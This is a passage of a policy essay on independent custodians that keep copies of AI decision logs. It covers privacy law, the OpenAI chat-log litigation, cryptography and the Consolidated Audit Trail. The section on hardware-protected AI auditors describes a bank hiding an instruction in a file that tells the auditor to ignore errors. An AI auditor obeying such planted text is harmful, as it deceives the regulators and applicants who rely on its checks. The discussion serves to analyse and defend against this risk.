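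Requiring two approvals can fail to protect data if neither approver has a reason to refuse. In Germany, the Luca contact-tracing app required both a health office and the venue to agree before anyone could decrypt visitors' details. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. According to the app's makers, the health office simulated an infection and the restaurant consented. The police then contacted 21 visitors, although the law allowed the data to be used only for tracing infections. For police requests, at least one approval should come from a judge or another person whose job includes refusing requests.

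A *search log* records every time someone looks at the data. § 63g of the Road Traffic Act, which covers parking permits, is a useful model. When an authority looks up a number plate, it must record the search terms, the date and time, the office that searched, and the data it retrieved. The authority may use this log only to check data protection, secure the data or keep the system running properly.

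The parking authority must delete the search log after 30 days. That is far too soon for a mirror log, because an applicant may learn of a suspicious search a year later. The custodian should keep each search entry at least as long as the loan record, and add the reason for the search and the names of the people who approved it. The custodian shouldn't hold the only copy of the search log. It could send the log's hashes to the same outside witnesses that check its Merkle roots, so that an employee couldn't erase an entry unnoticed.

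*Notice* gives people a chance to object. Section 41 of the Act lets people block the release of their details from the vehicle registers if they show that this would harm their legitimate interests. An authority can override the block for a strong public interest, such as prosecuting a crime, but must first hear the person unless a hearing would defeat the purpose. It can also override the block for certain legal claims, but must always hear the person first.

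A custodian could follow the same distinction. A judge who allows the police to search without notice should also set a date by which the custodian has to tell the person, because temporary secrecy can easily become permanent without a deadline.

Notifying applicants of a search conflicts with the Allianz idea that the trustee shouldn't know whose data it holds, because a custodian can't write to someone it can't identify. The bank could forward the letter, but it would then learn about the search. A separate contact register would avoid this. The custodian would give the register's operator the record number, and the operator would contact the applicant without seeing the loan record.

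*Published counts* show whether access is growing. Google has published figures on government requests for user data since 2010. The custodian should report how many requests it received from each type of reader, how many it refused and how many people's records it released. Counting only requests would be misleading, since a single request could cover all 2 million decisions the bank made that day. If a very small number might reveal an investigation, the custodian could publish a range instead.

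Finally, the applicant should be able to appeal a release before it happens, and a reader should be able to appeal a refusal. Under § 41, if the authority that imposed a block wants to maintain it, a higher authority makes the final decision. A court would be a better choice for a mirror log that covers public agencies.

An appeal is especially important if the custodian doesn't examine requests closely. Under § 43 of the Act, someone who requests vehicle register data is responsible for the request being lawful. The register normally checks only whether the request falls within the requester's tasks. A custodian that worked this way would approve almost any police request, because investigating crime is one of the police's tasks.

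### The pressure to widen access

Even a custodian with good controls has to obey the law, and the law can change. The obvious objection to a mirror log is that people will build it to hold companies accountable, and the police, intelligence services and lawyers will then use it for other purposes.

Good evidence supports this concern. Singapore's government said in 2020 that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for tracing COVID-19 contacts. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

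Germany's vehicle registers also serve purposes unrelated to traffic. Under § 39 of the Road Traffic Act, the authorities that run them may give a vehicle keeper's name and address to someone collecting certain public debts of at least €500, if the claim can't proceed without the data and getting them another way would be impossible or disproportionately difficult.

*Die Auto-Branche als verlängerter Arm der Geheimdienste* (Kurz, 2026), published by the news site netzpolitik.org in November, reports that the German car industry must secretly give intelligence services data about drivers and passengers on request. The data include sensor readings and information about behaviour. Industry associations want more clarity about how much the industry has to provide.

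The trustee proposal has expanded, although the trustee doesn't exist yet. In 2019, ADAC wanted the records used only for the purpose set by law, to establish whether the driver or the system was responsible. CITA then asked for unrestricted access to original safety and environmental data for official functions. By 2024, Bitkom listed sustainability reports for vehicle fleets and a data exchange for owners among the potential uses, and suggested that drivers might sell their data through a trustee.

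A mirror log is only one source of such data, however. The police can already ask the bank for a suspect's loan application, and the intelligence services' new access doesn't depend on a vehicle trustee. The additional risk comes mainly from having many companies' records in one place. An investigator could search the custodian's database once instead of asking 50 banks about one person, and could also search for everyone who fits a pattern. Separate custodians, or a ban on searches across banks, would reduce this risk.

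The strongest legal safeguard is a ban on using the data for other purposes. The Road Traffic Act forbids the seizure of parking data under other laws, and gives the same protection to personal data that the federal road research institute collects for accident research. A similar ban for mirror logs would stop prosecutors and litigants from using a general power to obtain them as evidence. The ban should expressly cover civil lawsuits, which can put pressure on the holder to keep and disclose large numbers of records, as OpenAI found in litigation over its chat logs.

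A complete ban would go too far, because it could protect the bank from an investigation into its own AI system and prevent an innocent person, like the driver with the speeding fine, from using their record as evidence. The law should allow investigations of the operator and let affected people use their own records, but forbid others from using those records against them. It could make a narrow exception for police to access an individual's record when investigating listed serious crimes.

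The custodian's internal controls address different parts of the objection. Two-person approval and search logs help prevent employees from reading records out of curiosity, but they can't block a valid court order. Notice and appeal help in civil cases, where there is usually time to object. Published counts of access give parliament and the press a chance to notice a gradual increase and react.

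None of these controls would do much against a law that requires secret access and forbids the custodian to disclose it. The custodian can only limit what it is able to hand over. A custodian that holds only cryptographic commitments can't produce an applicant's income, even under a secret order. If it holds encrypted records and splits the decryption key with a regulator and a court, the government would need one of them to help, and the court is more likely than the regulator to refuse.

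## Personal data and trade secrets in the copy

A mirror log makes operators more accountable by keeping more data about people, for longer and in more places. The second copy helps an applicant who disputes a refusal. But most of the bank's 2 million daily decisions are never disputed, and the custodian still stores the income and debts of all the people they affect.

### The GDPR questions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a *legal basis* for any use of personal data, including keeping a second copy. Consent is a poor basis for a mirror log, because an applicant could withdraw it at any time, and it isn't freely given if the bank won't consider the loan without it. If a law required mirror logs, the bank could rely on its legal obligation and a public custodian on its public task. A voluntary mirror log would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", which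 means weighing the value of trustworthy records against the applicants' privacy. Applicants could then object, and each successful objection would leave a gap in the log.

Health data and other sensitive categories need an additional justification, and records that don't look sensitive can fall into them. In *Dataverzameling en -deling voor onderzoek naar online kansspelen*, a study for the Dutch justice ministry, van der Vorst, Hanswijk and colleagues (2025) expected records of online gambling to fall into these categories, presumably because they can reveal an addiction.

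The *controller* decides why and how to process the data, while a *processor* only follows the controller's instructions. A storage company hired by the bank would normally be a processor. When the contract ended, the company would have to delete or return the data, as the bank chose, so the bank could legally get rid of the mirror log. The custodian therefore has to be the controller of its own copy. For the Dutch gambling vault, the Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa) makes the operator responsible for GDPR compliance, even if another company runs the vault for it. That makes sense while the data are in the operator's vault, but the Ksa is presumably the controller of the files it collects.

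The GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation* forbids the custodian from reusing the data for an incompatible purpose. But a later law can authorise such reuse, so the GDPR cannot replace a specific ban on using the mirror log against the people whose data it contains.

*Minimisation* means holding only the data that the purpose requires. For a scoring model, structured fields and a hash of the full record probably meet this test better than a full copy. Minimisation is harder for a mortgage chatbot, because the disputed advice is in the free text, where customers may also mention a divorce or an illness.

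The retention period should depend on the deadlines for complaints and lawsuits. Most contract claims in England, for example, must be brought within six years. Keeping loan records for 30 years because storage is cheap would be hard to defend.

The EU Court of Justice has limited how long a company may keep a copy of public register data. The German credit agency SCHUFA copied entries from the public insolvency register about people a court had released from their remaining debts. The register deleted these entries after six months, but SCHUFA kept them for three years. In December 2023 the court ruled that SCHUFA couldn't keep them longer than the register did. Keeping a mirror log longer than the original is easier to justify, because the log has to survive the bank's deletions and protects the people whose data it holds, but the law should expressly set the longer period.

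The right to erasure conflicts less than it seems to with a log that nobody may change, because it does not apply while the controller needs the data for a legal obligation, a public task or legal claims. If a bank recorded an applicant's income as 13,000 instead of 31,000, the applicant has a right to a correction. The custodian can add the correction and still keep the wrong figure, because it is an accurate record of what the bank used. Anyone who reads the original entry should also receive the correction.

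When the retention period ends, the custodian must delete the record. This doesn't have to break a Merkle tree, because the proofs for other records need the deleted record's hash but not its contents. In the tree of eight records, the custodian could delete record 3 and keep its hash, N3. N3 might still reveal something about the applicant, depending on how the bank calculated it.

### The court's limits on bulk retention

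A law requiring mirror logs would also have to respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice has repeatedly struck down laws that made companies keep data about everyone in case the authorities needed it later.

The first of these cases, *Digital Rights Ireland*, concerned a 2006 directive under which telecoms companies kept records of calls, emails and locations for six months to two years. The court annulled the directive in April 2014. It objected that the directive covered practically the whole European population, including people with no connection to serious crime. It also objected that the directive didn't limit access by objective criteria, require a court or independent body to approve requests, or require companies to keep the data in the EU.

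In *Tele2 Sverige* (December 2016), the court applied this reasoning to national laws in Sweden and the United Kingdom. It held that EU law doesn't allow general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime, even serious crime. Countries could still require targeted retention, such as for particular groups or places. The court also required authorities to get independent approval before accessing the data, except in urgent cases, and to notify the people affected once doing so would no longer harm the investigation. Later judgments allowed some exceptions, including temporary general retention during a serious threat to national security.

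These rulings don't directly cover a log of loan decisions. They were about rules on electronic communications, and the governments wanted the data to investigate the people it described. A mirror log is for investigating the bank, which already has to keep most of the same data. A sample of loan decisions couldn't replace a full log, since nobody knows in advance which applicant will complain.

But the underlying test of necessity and proportionality applies to any such law. The court used similar reasoning in June 2022, when it held that authorities couldn't keep every air passenger's travel data for five years. To keep a passenger's data beyond the first six months, they needed objective evidence connecting that passenger to terrorism or serious crime. A mirror log that the police could search freely would be much closer to these cases, so whether the log is lawful may depend on strict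 limits on access.

Chatbots raise a more serious problem. The court found that the 2006 directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact partly because it didn't cover the content of communications. A full copy of everyone's conversations with a general-purpose chatbot would consist almost entirely of content, so a law requiring one would probably fail. A law requiring only commitments, or full copies for a narrow use such as mortgage advice, would have a better chance.

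### The OpenAI chat logs

A copyright case in New York shows how a court can require a company to keep private records and then hand them over to others. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations joined the case. In May 2024 the publishers asked for ChatGPT logs related to their articles to establish whether the chatbot had reproduced their work.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would do either. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required it to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require deletion.

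In a letter to the judge the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would force it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses, schools and governments. Two days later, Wang (2025) issued a second *Order* refusing to reconsider. The district judge, Sidney Stein, also rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of some users, but the order also covered people who deleted a chat about their health.

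The duty to save further logs ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. The publishers and OpenAI had agreed on the terms, which the court approved on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified, wherever the users were.

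The next dispute was about who could read the logs. OpenAI stored old chats in compressed form, searchable by little more than details such as the date. To find every chat that mentioned The New York Times, it would have had to decompress billions of them, so the two sides negotiated a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion chats and later asked for 120 million, but then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

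OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, while the publishers wanted the whole sample. In her *Order* of 7 November, Wang sided with the publishers. She found that OpenAI hadn't explained why two safeguards were inadequate: its own removal of identifying details from the chats, and an existing protective order restricting how the parties may use evidence. She also cited a similar case in which a court had ordered Anthropic to produce a complete sample of 5 million records.

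OpenAI (2025) argued in its formal objection that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI mentioned people who use ChatGPT to write to a partner, ask about their immigration status or manage their money, and complained that the order didn't discuss proportionality. It added that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the other court never had to weigh these privacy concerns.

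A second group of plaintiffs, suing as a class, then obtained an order for the same 20 million chats. OpenAI (2025) reported in a December memorandum that Wang had refused to pause the orders while Stein reviewed them. Stein upheld both on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026), concluding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He also distinguished an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily. A court could likewise find that loan applicants provide their data voluntarily, although they can't get a loan without it.

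In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. They predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described them as anonymous and "recently discovered". The parties were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential settlement conference.

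The publishers requested sanctions in July. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the court to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of output logs. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports the publishers' claim that OpenAI misrepresented for two years how well it could search its data. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, an OpenAI engineer allegedly testified that the company had collected about 78 million de-identified chats before the lawsuit. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on these allegations. On 2 November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether some or all of the copyright case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

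A custodian's receipts would have helped with the allegation about deleted logs, because they would show how many logs existed and when. But a custodian with full copies would have been an obvious target for the preservation order, and its promise to delete records after six years would then have been no more reliable than OpenAI's promises to its users. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. Zero data retention, which the Justice Department tells prosecutors to examine in its memorandum, avoids the problem but also eliminates the vendor's evidence.

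The case also shows how hard it is to remove identities from free text. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that nobody can produce chats "in whole" and de-identify them exhaustively. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 English-language chats, some of which contained details such as the names of users' children. But removing too much can make the evidence less useful. Particle.news's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports the publishers' complaint that billions of redactions hid the names of news outlets and reporters, which they needed to search for.

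A custodian could reduce this conflict by storing a few searchable fields, such as the type of advice and the product, with each encrypted chat. It could then find the relevant chats without opening the rest. OpenAI's storage made such a search impractical.

### Pseudonyms and the Dutch rule

Pseudonymisation works better for structured records. The bank can replace the applicant's name with a code that it calculates from the customer number and a secret key. The same customer always gets the same code, so an investigator can follow one person's applications without knowing who that person is.

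The remaining details may still identify the person. A colleague who knows that someone with an income of 31,000 applied for a loan on the morning of 14 March could probably find the record. Because each person's code is always the same, the colleague could also find that person's other applications. Rounding the income and removing the exact time would make this harder, but an investigator may need the exact income and time to check the decision.

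In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A custodian would be unwise to rely on this ruling, because it holds detailed records and named applicants may complain to it about particular entries.

Under the Dutch gambling rules, only the operator can turn a player's identity into a pseudonym. The Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa) should not be able to reverse the pseudonyms or link them to people. In specific circumstances, such as a fraud investigation, it may require the operator to reveal a limited number of identities. The request must state the reason, the exact data required and how long the Ksa will keep them. The operator must confirm receipt within 72 hours and supply the data within four weeks.

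This is a sensible rule for a regulator, which can usually find suspicious patterns without names. Its drawback for an AI mirror log is that only the operator can identify anyone. If the bank collapsed or lost its key, the custodian might be unable to find an applicant's record. The bank could prevent this by giving the applicant the record number and storing an encrypted copy of the table of identities with another body.

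Privacy also limits research. Dutch operators must give anonymised data to gambling addiction researchers who request it, but van der Vorst and colleagues found that researchers can't link one player's data across operators. Someone who loses €300 at each of three sites appears as three people with moderate losses instead of one who lost €900. Each operator must also delete a player's citizen service number after identifying and registering them, so it can't use the number later to match records.

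Dialogic's *Data collection and sharing for research on games of chance* (2025), the English summary of the same study, lists four options. Improving the current system of separate requests would be the simplest, but wouldn't make the data easier to link. An intermediary could give each player the same pseudonym at every operator, or the national statistics office could collect and link the data itself. A decentralised platform with technical controls on access would be very secure but relatively complex, and operators would have to invest in it.

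The same choice would arise for loans. With a shared pseudonym for each person, researchers could find out whether every bank refuses the same people. The pseudonym would also make it much easier to search for everything about one person. Having a separate intermediary link the data for one approved study and then destroy the link looks safer than a permanent shared pseudonym.

### Splitting and destroying keys

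Encryption protects the records if someone steals the database but not the key. *Secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, is a common way to divide the key among a trustee, a regulator and a court so that any two of them can recover it.

Suppose the key is the number 42. Shamir's method chooses a random number, say 30, and calculates 42 + 30*x* for each holder, keeping only the remainder after division by 97:

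| Holder | *x* | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | 1 | 42 + 30 = 72 | 72 |
| Regulator | 2 | 42 + 60 = 102 | 5 |
| Court | 3 | 42 + 90 = 132 | 35 |

The shares are points on a line, and any two points determine it. The trustee and the regulator subtract 72 from 5 to get −67, which is 30 modulo 97. They then subtract 30 from 72 to recover the key, 42. The trustee alone learns nothing about the key, because a share of 72 fits every key from 0 to 96. Real systems use far larger numbers.

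Two holders of key shares can still collude, or receive orders from the same government. If two of them lose their shares, all the records become unreadable. If one key opens the whole database, recovering it for one applicant exposes everyone else's records. The custodian should use a different key for each record and split the master key that protects those keys. Encryption also prevents the quality checks that Ksa runs on gambling data, unless somebody decrypts a sample.

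Separate keys also make *crypto-erasure* possible. To delete one applicant's record, the custodian destroys its key and leaves the encrypted data in place. If the Merkle tree contains hashes of the encrypted records, every proof still works. At 2 million records a day, 32-byte keys take up 64 MB a day, the same as the hashes. Using one key per day would save nearly all of this space, but the custodian could then erase records only a whole day at a time.

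Crypto-erasure works only if every copy of the key is destroyed, including backups and any shares from which someone could rebuild it. Even then, the data may become readable again if someone later breaks the encryption. Regulators may not all accept that destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. The French authority, CNIL, wrote in 2018 that destroying keys on a blockchain comes close to the effect of erasure, but did not say that it is the same. The custodian should also delete the encrypted data where it can.

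A court can order the custodian not to destroy a key, as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI not to delete its logs. Crypto-erasure, which makes a record unreadable by destroying its key, protects the applicant only if it happens before the court issues such an order. The bank shouldn't be able to trigger erasure alone, because it could then use it to hide an embarrassing record.

### Why a plain hash may hide nothing

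A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values. If the bank gives the custodian a plain SHA-256 hash of an applicant's number, anyone with the hash can calculate the hash of 000000000, then 000000001, and so on until one matches. A modern graphics card can calculate more than a billion of these hashes a second.

| What the bank hashes | Possible values | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
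|---|---|---|
| A date of birth in the last 100 years | About 36,500 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A nine-digit number | 1 billion | 1 second |
| The same number with a secret 128-bit random value | At least 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

The Dutch citizen service number is even easier to guess. It has nine digits, but a checking rule excludes about ten out of eleven combinations, which leaves roughly 91 million. Even a table of hashes for all one billion combinations would take up only 32 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An attacker could build it once and then instantly look up the number behind any hash.

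Hashing a whole loan record instead of one number may still leave the income easy to guess. Someone who knows everything else in the record could try every whole number up to 200,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one produces the same hash. This is a risk for AI log formats that replace the raw input with a hash, unless the operator adds a secret value before hashing.

The random value, or salt, in a *salted commitment* prevents guessing only if it stays secret. Websites often store a salt next to each hashed password, which stops an attacker from using one table for all users. But an attacker who has the salt can still try a billion identity numbers in a second. The bank also needs a new salt for each record, because reusing one would give an applicant the same hash every time and reveal which records belong to the same person.

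Salted commitments make deletion simple. Once the bank and the applicant have destroyed the record and the secret value, the 32 bytes left in the tree reveal practically nothing about the applicant. The same property is also their main weakness as evidence, because nobody can check a commitment without the secret value, which the bank may lose or withhold. Sending the applicant a copy of the value with the refusal letter is therefore an important safeguard.

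### Checks inside protected hardware

A custodian may be able to check records without reading them. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer chip that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip itself signs the remote attestation.

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) puts an AI auditor inside such an environment. For the bank, it could work like this:

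1. The bank hashes every file it wants checked and gives the auditor the signed list, so that it can't swap a file later.
2. The custodian sends a question, such as "Does every refusal letter in this batch give a reason?"
3. The auditor searches the bank's files and reads those it needs. Both sides add each request and response to a shared hash chain.
4. The custodian receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", with a signature but no explanation.

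The auditor's full reasoning goes into a report that only the bank can decrypt and that the bank could produce in court. Rowstron tested the prototype on the software behind 21 published computer science papers, checking whether the code had five properties that the papers described. The prototype distinguished matching code from deliberately mismatched code, but judging thousands of loan decisions would be a different task.

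Each answer is one of four options and carries at most 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a database or an AI model. But a nine-digit identity number needs only 30 bits, so a dishonest questioner could extract two such numbers in one session. The bank would also have to limit the number of sessions and reject questions about individuals unless the questioner had a good reason for asking.

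*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using the same kind of hardware to record decisions as they happen. The system is for a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications and keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. For each application, the hardware signs a record linking hashes of the original document and the cleaned-up text given to the model with the versions of the model and rules, the time and the result. An appeals body can then check that the agency used the approved model on the right document, without revealing the rules to the applicant.

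Both designs require the reader to trust the chip's maker, whose keys prove that the hardware is genuine. Somebody also has to inspect the approved program, because attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether it has mistakes. Physical attacks are a particular concern when the bank owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. A bank with those keys could forge an attestation.

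An AI auditor adds risks. The bank could hide an instruction in a file telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the system can't fully prevent this, and relies on the hash chain to preserve evidence of what the auditor read. One version of the system runs a small model entirely inside the protected hardware. The other sends some of the data to a more capable model outside, so the bank's customers would also have to trust that model's provider.

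Cryptographic alternatives, such as zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption (which allows calculations on data without decrypting them), would need less trust in hardware. Bicakci considers both impractical for large language models at present. They may be feasible for a small scoring model.

### Trade secrets

A mirror log can reveal how a bank's model works even if the bank never hands over the model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of ten facts about the applicant plus a fixed starting value:

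score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

The model has 11 unknown numbers, *w*₀ to *w*₁₀. Someone with the inputs and exact scores from 11 sufficiently different records can solve for all of them. More complex models need more records, but a custodian receiving 2 million a day has plenty to train an imitation. A rival could use the imitation to copy the bank's pricing, and applicants could use it to find out which answers to change.

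The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret and has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Giving a copy to a custodian with a duty of confidentiality needn't end that protection. An AI agent's log may also contain other companies' secrets, such as a supplier's prices, and those companies may not know the copy exists.

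Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities, and others involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure that data and delete it once they no longer need it. There are exceptions, for example for criminal proceedings. The duty covers logs that an authority obtains from a provider under Article 21. It is less clear that the duty would cover a private trustee in a voluntary scheme, so the trustee's licence or contract should impose the same requirements. A public custodian would also need an exemption from freedom of information requests, because without one a competitor could request the records.

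Confidentiality shouldn't prevent applicants from challenging a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

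A mirror log could follow the same procedure. The applicant would receive their own inputs, the result and the main reasons, while the court could get the exact score and the weights if it needed them. The custodian rarely needs the model. A salted commitment to the model file lets an expert confirm later that the bank has handed over the version it used in March. If the bank might lose the file, it could deposit an encrypted copy with the custodian and split the key, so that the custodian could preserve the model but not use it.

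## Cost, security and effects on behaviour

Storage would be a small part of a custodian's budget. Six years of the bank's full records take up about 22 TB, which costs about $6,000 a year to store at 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage. Staff, security and correcting faulty records would cost far more. The best evidence of how such costs can grow comes from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central copy of order records from the US stock and options markets. CAT isn't an AI system, but thousands of firms have to send their records to it.

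### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the records available before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT): separate audit trails for shares and options, and "blue sheets", which brokers filled in on request. Blue sheets covered completed trades but not changed or cancelled orders. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error.

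The SEC proposed a single log 20 days after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024. SIFMA (2026), a trade body for brokers, says the whole process took almost 14 years.

Brokers and exchanges report each order when they create or receive it, and again each time they pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. If a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it. The operating company, FINRA CAT, links the reports into one history per order. FINRA CAT belongs to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body.

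Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade and receive a list of errors by noon. They have until the third day to send corrections, and regulators get the corrected, linked data on the sixth day. A firm therefore has several hours to alter a record before reporting it, although the other party's report would expose many such changes.

The 2016 plan set an initial limit of 5% on the error rate. FINRA retired its older audit trail in September 2021, after deciding that CAT data were reliable enough. It had required an average error rate of at most 5% before corrections and 2% after. These figures are limits rather than measured error rates. They cover faults that software can detect, such as a missing field or an order that doesn't link to anything, so a false record in the right format would pass. In 2026 the SEC was still asking whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error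 rate, and whether its data were accurate enough to replace blue sheets.

### Why it cost more than planned

The CAT's operating budget has been well above the original estimate, even after large cuts:

| | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate in 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | $248 million |
| 2025 budget as revised in May | $228 million |
| 2025 budget as revised in November | $188 million |
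| Budget for 2026 | $156 million |

SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the overruns on flaws in funding and governance. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also blames the funding model. Both are partly right, but the volume of data also explains much of the overruns. The plan projected 14.6 trillion records a year, and the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024. The main US feed of options prices grew from a median of 8.8 billion quotes a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

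The plan allowed $3.82 per million records. The first 2025 budget comes to $1.61 per million events reported in 2024. If planned records and reported events are comparable, the CAT was cheaper per record than planned but had over ten times as many records.

That doesn't excuse its managers, who could have cut the scope sooner. Much of the later saving came from keeping and processing less data. The exchanges may now delete options market makers' quotes after six months and all other data after three years. Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* reports that changes proposed in December 2025 were expected to save another $55 million to $73 million a year.

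At $1.61 per million, the bank's 730 million records a year would cost about $1,200. The real price would be far higher, because a custodian needs staff and security however few records it holds, so fixed costs probably matter more than volume for a loan system. Volume could matter more with AI agents that create dozens of records per task, so a custodian should be able to drop low-value records without waiting years for permission.

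The CAT's budget also excludes what firms spend on reporting. In 2016 the SEC estimated the total cost to the industry at about $1.7 billion a year, roughly 30 times its estimate for running the central system, although much of this replaced spending on older reports. In Europe, ESMA similarly found that matching and correcting reports cost companies more than submitting them.

### The dispute over who pays

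The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT jointly, and each has one vote on how to run it. By FINRA's count, four groups of exchanges under common ownership held 21 of the 27 votes in October 2025. Brokers can advise but not vote. Giving them votes would be difficult because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law doesn't allow outsiders to vote on the committees that run such plans.

A funding model approved in 2023 split the cost of each trade equally among the exchanges, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Brokers therefore paid two thirds of the cost but had no vote on the budget. The American Securities Association, another industry group, challenged the model in court.

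In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's approval. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) explains that the court objected because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their third on to brokers, who could then end up paying everything, and that it did not object to the three-way split itself. The SEC had also left the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis.

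The CAT stopped sending out invoices in November 2025 and drew on its reserves. The exchanges' jointly owned company warned of "significant uncertainty" about whether the system could continue. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar but temporary funding model. It bans exchanges from charging brokers a separate fee for the exchanges' share, and the CAT can't bill brokers after 31 March 2028. Opponents went back to court within days of the approval.

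On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). FINRA, SIFMA and several exchange companies had supported funding through Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the exchanges still run the CAT.

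Randall reports that the plan would remove more than $100 million in annual costs. Most of that figure probably reflects earlier reforms, since the budget had already fallen by $92 million. Public funding would affect who controls the spending more than who finally pays for it. The law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on exchanges, which in practice pass them to brokers, who pass them to customers, so investors could still end up paying.

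If a levy on banks pays for an AI custodian, the banks should be able to see and challenge the custodian's budget. The body that sets the budget shouldn't be able to make others pay most of it.

### Removing personal data

The original plan required the CAT to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. The SEC waived the most sensitive of these in 2020 and exempted the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the old data.

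Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers. The broker converts the customer's social security number into a code, and a separate part of the CAT converts that code into a second one. Regulators have to ask the broker for the customer's identity. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may have several identity documents and so several codes.

Removing the names from the central log left some risk. Requests for names now go through blue sheets, which can take ten business days. An industry group told the SEC that a single response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. A mirror log that relies on pseudonyms therefore needs a secure way to request identities.

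### What the CAT's problems mean for a mirror log

Many of the CAT's problems came from choices that another custodian could avoid:

| Problem | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost grew with trading | Both | Any full copy grows with volume, but the plan also included vast numbers of options quotes |
| Complex linking | Tracing orders across firms | Separate logs would need linking too, whereas most loan decisions involve one bank |
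| Converting file formats | Project design | The CAT accepts several formats and pays to make them uniform |
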